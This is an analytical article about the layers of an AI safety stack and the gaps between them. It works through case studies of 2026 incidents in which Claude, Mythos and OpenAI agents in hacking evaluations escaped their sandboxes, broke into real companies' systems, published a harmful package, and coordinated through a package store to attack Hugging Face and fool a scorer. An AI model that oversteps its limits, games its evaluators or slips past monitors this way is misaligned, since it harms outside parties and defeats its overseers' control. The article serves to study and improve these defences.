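# Risks that fall between the layers of an AI safety stack

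## How a layered AI safety stack works and where gaps form

An AI safety stack is the full set of safeguards around one AI system. Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, combine several safeguards to prevent harm. They filter the text that goes into a model, train the model to refuse dangerous work, confine the computer it acts on, check what it produces, and monitor the results. Each safeguard is a layer with its own purpose and usually its own team.

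The layered arrangement matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, open web pages and edit files, sometimes for hours and without a person approving each step. When an agent fails, it may delete a database rather than just give a bad answer, as a chatbot would. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Much of the trouble came from assumptions built into each layer about the others.

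### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop's login page has stopped working and to fix it.

The request first reaches an input filter, usually a small AI model that sorts text before the main model reads it. The filter can reject a request for malware. It lets through an honest question about a login page, but everything the agent reads later is also input. For example, the agent might open a forum thread about the fault where a stranger has hidden a line telling any AI to send the shop's passwords to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic runs a probe over file contents, web pages and command output before they enter the agent's context, the text the model works from. The probe passes suspicious passages on with a warning, so the protection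 depends on the model heeding it.

That habit comes from safety training, the second layer. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful tasks and for keeping to what the user asked. Because the model has the request, the forum thread, the warning and its own plan in its context, it can abandon a bad plan before it produces a command for another layer to check. Anthropic's engineers note that defences of this sort change what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it could do. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Researchers in alignment and reinforcement learning (training by reward) are usually responsible for this layer.

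The agent now tries to run the shop's code and install a missing software package. Its commands execute in a sandbox, an isolated computer with limits on which files, machines and network addresses they can reach. The sandbox blocks a connection to a forbidden address whatever the agent's reason for making it, so this layer is hard to bypass through persuasion. But because it doesn't assess what commands mean, it also doesn't prevent harm inside the sandbox. If the shop's only copy of the customer records is there, the agent can erase it. Infrastructure or security engineers usually run sandboxes, though another company may run them during testing. The environments in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came from Irregular, an outside evaluation partner.

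An output classifier checks what the model produces, which is the draft answer in a chat or each proposed command, before it executes, in the case of an agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model replaces the human approver. If our agent goes beyond its task and tries to rewrite the shop's payment settings, the classifier should block the command. Anthropic's engineers report that auto mode catches roughly 83% of such "overeager" behaviour. A trust-and-safety group is typically responsible for filters and classifiers against misuse. At Anthropic this is the Safeguards team, which includes policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering staff. The team also influences how the company trains its models.

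Monitoring, the fifth layer, uses the records an agent leaves: transcripts of its reasoning and actions, network logs, and logins. A monitor can connect steps that look innocent individually. A monitor that runs in real time can end the task, but one that reads transcripts a week later can only establish what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that before the summer the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. OpenAI's technical report on its own incident says the company had aimed its monitoring of models' written reasoning mainly at internal coding work, and less at research. Security staff tend to watch networks and logins while research staff watch the reasoning, so each team may have only part of the evidence.

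When the monitor raises an alert, a person on call has to decide whether the agent's behaviour is normal for its task and whether to halt it. This person is the last layer that can stop harm in progress, and has less time to act than any other layer.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

A layered AI safety stack is based on defence in depth, which means using several independent, overlapping safeguards so that when one fails another still holds. Nuclear engineers, among others, have long worked this way. The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known illustration of the idea, in which each barrier between a hazard and its victim is a slice of Swiss cheese with holes. Some holes are latent failures, such as a poor design or a bad management decision, which can exist for years. Others are active failures, which are errors by people on the front line. *The Swiss cheese model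 of safety incidents*, an article on the metaphor's use in patient safety, describes holes that open and close at random, with harm occurring when they line up.

But chance poorly describes how an AI agent behaves. An agent stuck on a task may try one route after another until it finds an opening, so even a rare alignment of holes matters. The picture also doesn't show how a hole in one slice can open a hole in the next, which is how several of the failures of 2026 happened.

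Official and scholarly reviews now treat layering as standard practice. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring to limit the damage when any one of them fails. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the controls by the stages of an agent's work: input checks where the agent takes in information, verification where it plans, permission gates and sandboxes where it acts, and anomaly detection where it reviews its results, with tamper-evident logs throughout. This scheme helps show where controls go, but is less help in judging how much protection they provide together.

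*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers multiplies their failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. If ten techniques always fail together, they protect no better than one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven techniques for making models safe and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though their analysis was theoretical and involved no measurement.

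### What counts as a gap

Every layer works only under certain conditions. It enforces some of these conditions itself, and the rest are its assumptions. A sandbox that relies on a firewall, for example, assumes that somebody has configured the firewall correctly. A layer's guarantee is what it delivers when its assumptions hold. An interface is the point where one layer relies on another layer, a person or an organisation. A gap between layers is an assumption of one layer that no other layer, person or organisation guarantees.

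A gap between layers can be small. Anthropic once used two classifiers against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. One classifier read the user's inputs and the other read the model's outputs. A jailbreak could use "food flavorings" as a code word for chemical reagents, and an answer about how to use food flavorings looks harmless to a classifier that has not read the question. Each classifier depended on harm being visible in its own half of the conversation, which nothing in the stack guaranteed. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the output together with the input.

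A weak layer, unlike a gap between layers, does its own job badly even when everything it relies on is in order. Auto mode's classifier, for example, lets through about 17% of overeager actions. The remedy there is a better classifier, whereas checking each half of the conversation separately with greater accuracy would have done little about the food flavourings.

A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail at once for the same reason, as when two AI judges with similar training both miss the same dangerous command. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of AI judges shared many of their misses, while a judge and a fixed set of rules failed almost independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software that AI models write, defend and test, because models of common origin tend to overlook the same flaws. A gap may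 cause a common-cause failure if several layers rely on the same assumption and nobody guarantees it. But two judges can miss the same command without either relying on the other, and a gap can make a single layer fail while the rest keep working.

### Four ways a gap forms

The simplest way for a gap to form is for people working on one layer to hold a false belief about another. In the cybersecurity tests behind the Claude incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Neither company knew about the open connection until a review in late July. That review relied on a similar assumption, since Anthropic searched only the transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, about 141,000 in total. The search missed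 transcripts from other tests that also had access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them only in August.

A gap can also form when somebody switches off one layer because another seems sufficient, often for a good reason. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it try, so it runs a reduced-safeguard evaluation, a test with some layers switched off. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their tests without the classifiers that guard their public products. In Anthropic's words, this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The sandbox then has to provide protection that normally comes from several layers, and there is a gap unless someone verifies that it can. Anthropic later admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

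The missing layers would probably have made a difference. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that vets risky commands, on a set of the recorded runs, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The result is preliminary, and the company ran the experiment itself, knowing what had gone wrong, but it suggests that the classifiers were not redundant. Ordinary products involve the same trade-off. Anthropic offers a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run unattended, on the reasoning that strong isolation allows looser oversight. This is sensible as long as the container is secure.

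A permitted service can also become a route around a boundary. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection in the tests concerned, but they needed software packages. To reduce contact with the outside, the company let them use Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that could download from the internet. The agents first used the store to swap notes, which required no flaw because the login OpenAI had given them allowed them to write files. Later, before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, agents exploited flaws in the store to make it send requests on their behalf. Both the network boundary and the separation between agents were unsound because the store could relay the agents' traffic and hold their messages.

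Finally, a warning may reach someone who lacks the authority or context to act on it. On 27 June, eleven days before the agents began the activity that led to Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using the package store as a message board and a stepping stone, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that another internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, yet the leaders who handled a further security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed.

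The alarm worked on 27 June. According to OpenAI, the main problem was a lack of context, because people in different places each knew part of what was happening and nobody had put the parts together. Authority also matters, and the staff OpenAI pages can now end an experiment. Anthropic had a similar but less dramatic problem in its training work. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

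### Redundant on the diagram, dependent in practice

Two layers of a safety stack can fail together if they depend on the same thing, just as two smoke alarms can fail together if they run off one fuse. Diagrams of the stack usually show the layers in a row, each as a separate chance to stop the harm, so they don't reveal these shared dependencies. Finding them requires asking what must be true for each layer to work and checking whether any answer appears more than once.

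In the Claude tests, almost every layer depended on the assumption that the test machine could not reach the internet. The containment consisted of that isolation, and running without classifiers was reasonable only because of it. The prompt stated as fact that the machine had no internet access, and the model's safety training, which Anthropic had left in place, had to work from what the prompt said. Claude therefore treated real companies' systems as simulated parts of an exercise for most of each run. One wrong setting had opened the sandbox, removed the justification for running without classifiers, and misdirected the safety training, so the layers were not independent protections.

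Safety training did keep some independence from the other layers. One of the three models in Anthropic's first disclosure stopped its attack after noticing that the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. That evidence came from the machine, not the prompt. Independent evidence like this can allow one layer to be right when the others are wrong, but it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since another of the three models recognised that its target was real and continued anyway.

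A new layer therefore adds most when it uses information that the existing layers do not. Dung and Mai argue that a technique with its own distinct failures may deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails alongside the rest. Sometimes a small change can reduce the dependence between layers. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the network configuration before every evaluation, and to write boundaries into the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open, whereas the claim would be false and would mislead the model.

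## Tracing how Claude evaluations reached real systems

Tracing an incident also starts with asking what must be true for each layer to work. The investigator then establishes what was true and who could have noticed the difference. The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 suit this approach because the company published a great deal about them and later changed its mind about what they meant.

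Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion at Hugging Face, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Claude could have reached the internet in 141,006 test runs, and in six of them it had entered the systems of real organisations, three in total. The earliest of these runs was in April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed an intruder.

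All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers hide secret information (the flag) on a machine and ask the model to break in and fetch it. Irregular had built the exercises around invented companies, and Claude had internet access in all of them, although the prompt stated that it did not.

### What Claude believed and what was true

"Belief" here is shorthand for what a model wrote in its reasoning, which may not be the whole story.

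Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a person who used a fictional company's chat application. It mistook a real company's website for part of the exercise because the name Irregular had invented matched a real domain. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude took about 1,800 actions on the simulated target before it looked elsewhere and found the real one. Claude made the same mistake about the same company in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account.

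Claude Mythos 5 found a document in which another invented company told its new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Claude published a harmful package under that name, expecting the invented company's machines to install it. The registry it used was PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, though Claude believed it was a simulation. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen real systems had already run it. Anthropic now thinks that all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner, which was meant to find harmful packages, apparently treated anything from PyPI as safe to install. The scanner leaked the firm's credentials, which Claude used to enter the firm's live database. Claude thought the scanners were scripted actors in the exercise.

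The third model was an unreleased Anthropic research model. Its target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours, and did so partway through the run. The runs in these incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a target could expire before the model had finished. Claude scanned roughly 9,000 other machines looking for the missing one. It concluded that the neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors, but they belonged to unrelated organisations, and Claude broke into one of them.

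In the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, Claude behaved better at first. It accidentally cut its target off from the network, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's own test software. Claude tried seven more times during the run. It also searched for another way to the flag and entered a third party's machine in the process.

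In two of the four incidents, the exercise was already impossible and the model had no working way to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target.

### The assumptions, layer by layer

The table sets out the layers in these tests. The last row concerns only the January run.

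| Layer | What it assumed | What was true | Who could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The machine had no internet access, so Claude needed no list of forbidden systems | The connection was open | Anthropic, by trying an outside connection from the test machine |
| Sandbox | Network settings kept traffic inside, and invented names belonged to nobody | Traffic could leave, and one name matched a real domain | Irregular before each run, and Anthropic as its customer |
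| Safety training | The prompt described the environment correctly, or the model would notice if it didn't | The description was false, and the models explained away many of the signs | Anthropic's alignment researchers, with a test that mixed real and simulated signs |
| Classifiers (switched off) | The sandbox would contain whatever they would have blocked | The sandbox was open | Whoever at Anthropic approved the reduced safeguards |
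| Monitoring | For a sealed exercise, reading a sample of transcripts afterwards was enough | Claude had entered real systems, and neither company noticed for months | Anthropic and Irregular, from transcripts or network logs |
| Stop command | A model could end a task it couldn't finish | The command failed | Anthropic, which was responsible for the test software |

Trying to open an outside connection before the run would have exposed the false assumption in each of the first four rows. Either company could have done this quick check. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August, suggests why neither did. Irregular sometimes provides controlled internet access on purpose, since real attackers use the internet, and it now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each exercise's setup and assumptions with customers. It seems the two companies had no shared record of whether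 this environment should have internet access.

Anthropic and Irregular also emphasize different things about the instructions. Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular says that, in the exercise with the unlucky name, the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Both can be right, because instructions can tell a model where its target is without forbidding it to look elsewhere.

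Sampling transcripts was a poor way to check containment. Anthropic has not published the share of transcripts it reviewed, but if it had read a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. For a random hundredth, it would have been about 6%. The PyPI incident happened in a single run, so a one-tenth sample would have had a 90% chance of missing it. A reviewer who opened the right transcript would still have had to notice the problem, probably hundreds of turns in, among pages of hacking that the model was supposed to be doing. An alarm on any unexpected outside connection avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require judging which hacking is legitimate.

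Anthropic said in July that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked all of this activity. It later tested that claim on the recorded runs, with mixed results. The classifiers against cyber misuse triggered in all three of the original incidents, within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But they were probably reacting to the instructions, which describe an attack exercise. They would have ended the evaluation near its start. The auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

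In the most worrying result, an offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning and showed only the messages, commands and results. The prompt had included a false statement about the network. Mythos 5 relied on this in its reasoning, writing that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes accepted the claim.

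### How the three models treated signs that their targets were real

In Anthropic's July account, newer models appeared to behave better. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on after recognising that a system was real. Mythos 5, the next oldest, suspected as much but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest, stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three cases, though it also drew "cautious optimism" from them.

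The company then replayed parts of the runs many times, changing one thing at a time. For Opus 4.7, the important factor was permission. When the model was asked during the attack whether the company it was attacking was real, its answer was yes 89% of the time, and when asked whether it was authorised to be there, its answer was yes 75% of the time. It had inferred authorisation from the shared name and from being able to reach the site from the exercise network, so it was relying on the sandbox to define what it was allowed to attack. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, and Opus 4.7 still acted against the site in about two-thirds of replays. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, nearly all of it just reading pages or data, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

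Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic showed the results of its commands, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only about 1% to be real. When researchers added stronger signs of reality just before it committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

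Reminders of the exercise's scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This matters for Anthropic's decision to have testers write boundaries into the prompt as instructions, since those instructions may be thousands of turns old by the time they are needed. The experiment doesn't directly test that remedy, because the model was already well into a harmful course of action. An instruction present from the start might prevent the model from beginning one.

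The research model behaved better than Mythos 5, but not as well as it first seemed. It spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had found was real, and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. If it tends to repeat its earlier decisions, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but in either case the original outcome looks lucky.

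### The UK institute's incident, where internet access was deliberate

The prompt could still explain all of this, since a model told it is offline has some reason to think websites are fake. A British case helps test that explanation, because the testers had allowed internet access on purpose.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in ten of those runs and took 19 separate actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried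 to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It was therefore relying on safety training to supply a limit it had not written down, though nobody had guaranteed that the training would do so. It had also judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The gap came from a once reasonable assumption that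 had gone out of date, not from a misunderstanding about the network.

AISI caught the problem much sooner. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitor for the evaluation itself, though one might have blocked the behaviour as it happened. In October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber testing.

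### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. On 31 August it called them a failure of operational security together with two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the same post, it acknowledged that it had relied on a single layer. In September it said that it should never have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

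A sealed sandbox would almost certainly have prevented these incidents, as Anthropic maintains, because Claude left through an open connection and didn't have to break anything to get out. This supports the operational reading, but the same reasoning applies to other layers. A model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would also have prevented most of the harm. When several conditions were each necessary, naming one of them as the cause is partly a decision about who should fix the problem.

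A better test of the alignment reading is to keep the environment the same and change the model. Anthropic did this with a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The environment alone can't explain so wide a spread. The absolute rates are less reliable, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

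The AISI incident doesn't have that second weakness, since the internet there was real. Mythos 5 stood out again. The incident's own weaknesses are that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to think no legitimate solution existed, and that AISI can't say when the agents understood they were affecting real people. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

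Anthropic also thinks a choice it made in training Mythos 5 probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it hasn't found a single root cause. The company trained two versions, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Staff found the version without this practice much more usable, and alignment tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic released that version, a choice it now calls a mistake.

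On this evidence, the August reading is better. Acting on the July reading would have been the easiest way to prevent a repeat, but it would have left the safety-training layer unrepaired, and that layer matters most where testers or customers deliberately allow internet access. The admission also went against Anthropic's interests, which makes it more credible. Still, Anthropic made nearly all of these measurements on its own models, often using other Claude models as graders.

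There is no outside confirmation yet. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October it published a review separate from that investigation, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a company document from August. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on that document, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

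### One supplier, three laboratories

Irregular's error affected several laboratories. Anthropic notified Irregular of the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident. OpenAI had also told its models that they had no internet access, and one attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name.

Meta's incident became public in the first week of August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how Meta governs decisions to test with reduced safeguards, a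 question that also applies to Anthropic's incidents.

This was a common-cause failure across competing companies. Each had its own models and safety staff, but all three trusted an environment from the same supplier, Irregular. The supplier was also working fast. Irregular says it runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and it blames the name clash on human error, because the real domain was little known and a background check missed it.

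Irregular also maintains that the later disclosures all concern one underlying issue, from a single evaluation scenario, and are "not materially separate incidents". That description fits the name clash but fits Anthropic's account less well, because Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved the open connection, but only one involved the name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that Irregular gave no dates, no named owners for its fixes and no criteria by which an outsider could check them.

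The full number of incidents is therefore uncertain. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million of its own transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. METR (2026), which runs its own evaluations, reported in August that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Irregular, the company best placed to count incidents across laboratories, told The Record in August that there were "no current open issues", but declined to clarify whether that meant misconfigurations or incidents not yet disclosed.

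## Tracing how OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face

The Claude incidents began with an internet connection that should have been closed. OpenAI had closed the direct internet connection in its own tests and provided a package store as a substitute, but in July 2026 its agents used that store to reach Hugging Face's production systems.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

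### The test environment

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off its production classifiers and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. From 7 July it launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

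Each agent worked in its own isolated container and got its software packages through the store, JFrog's Artifactory. Some of OpenAI's other research work also had limited web access through a separate cache.

Two layers relied on the store. The network boundary relied on it to fetch only packages, because anything it fetched for an agent had already crossed the boundary. The separation between agents relied on it to hide each agent's activity from the others. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to do that. Nobody at OpenAI guaranteed that it would, so there was a gap between the layers. OpenAI widened the gap by giving many agents the same login.

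### From package store to way out

The first agents to misuse the store were in training and couldn't get files they needed for their tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make the store fetch them, but discovered that it could write a file to the store. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own notes.

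The table shows the agents' path from these notes to Hugging Face and finally into OpenAI's own cloud. The right-hand column lists the trust relation each step depended on.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the store | The shared login could write files, and OpenAI relied on the store to keep agents apart |
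| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | The network boundary relied on the store to fetch only packages |
| 26 June | Became administrators of the store | The store relied on a faulty check of login credentials |
| 8–9 July | Started a new message board and reached the internet again | The boundary and the separation still relied on the store after OpenAI had repaired it |
| 9 July | Took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | The application accepted requests without a login |
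| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset | Hugging Face relied on users to keep their credentials secret |
| 11 July | Ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | The servers processed datasets from users on the assumption that they were harmless |
| 11–13 July | Spread to other Hugging Face systems | Those systems accepted credentials taken from the first servers |
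| 19 July | Became administrators of part of OpenAI's cloud | The store accepted a credential made with a key that agents had stolen six days earlier |

Until 9 July, every trust relation in the table was inside OpenAI, and OpenAI could have removed it. After that, the agents relied on other people's mistakes, which are easy to find on the open internet for anyone who can search for days. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on a total of 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

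### Twelve hundred agents and a check that didn't exist

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Among 533 agents active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One of them, which had a large budget, handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents announced risky steps in advance so that others could object, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group. One agent suggested on the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It dropped the idea when another agent, which had found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, objected that this would be social engineering.

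The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI classifier labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, with the scorer as the main motive for about 60. The accounts therefore differ in emphasis, though the METR and Redwood version has more published evidence.

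OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had generated and passed.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few limited what they did, and one refused to take part. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job, and others wrote that there was nobody to tell. It is unclear whether a reporting channel would have helped, since so few agents looked for one.

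### The warnings, in order

The internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. On the same day, agents in unrelated research found six Hugging Face users' credentials in public and used them to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay to the wider internet. The technical report doesn't say whether the team also saw this, or whom it told about what it did see.

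No one clearly owned the decision about whether strange behaviour in training counted as a security incident. A researcher could reasonably have seen it as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. This is common, and the usual response is to fix the task. A security engineer would have seen a breach of the network boundary. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit its categories for safety and security incidents. Training continued. According to a timeline compiled from an OpenAI conference talk (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*), the company began training its "highly persistent" model, which had access to the store and the messages in it, on 11 June.

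On 27 June, the on-call staff who traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run also found the message board. They apparently didn't know that agents had become administrators of the store the evening before, because responders found evidence of that only on 5 July. Without knowing this, the staff could easily explain scanning during a hacking test.

OpenAI says the staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required. It doesn't say who made the final decision, or whether the researchers running the test were involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded from the report that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert those researchers. If so, the people who knew what normal behaviour looked like in this test never got to judge the agents' behaviour.

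The agents kept their administrator access for another week and then overloaded the store, which went down late on 4 July. The outage brought in responders who might not otherwise have got involved. On 5 July the responders found an unauthorised user account and scripts that could run commands, took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days they removed the shared login from new work and blocked the vulnerable part of the software, and on 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog.

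The response was quick and competent for a software vulnerability. But the leaders in charge of it didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant for agents to be coordinating, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. They replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased the messages. They left the store between the agents and the internet, and the permissions agents needed to install packages still let them create folders in it. Responders were responsible for repairing the store, but nobody seems to have been responsible for asking why agents from separate tests had been working together to attack it.

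On 7 July, OpenAI approved the restart of its cyber evaluations. The published accounts omit who approved it and on what conditions. The repair held at first, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new store came online, an agent reached a public website. Later that day, agents began leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

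OpenAI apparently based the restart on whether it had fixed the known flaw. It should have tested whether agents could still communicate or get out. The observations of the late-May team and the on-call staff of 27 June would have suggested that test, but there is no sign that those observations reached whoever approved the restart.

**11 to 13 July.** Nobody at OpenAI knew that the intrusion was happening. Hugging Face detected it and locked the agents out on 13 July. By then most of the attack had stopped, for a reason that is still unknown. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, ended at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. The shutdown doesn't seem to have been a deliberate response, since OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion a week later.

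Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had taken any OpenAI data. Apparently it was nobody's job to check whether OpenAI's own agents might be the attackers, although those agents had been looking for test material on Hugging Face for days.

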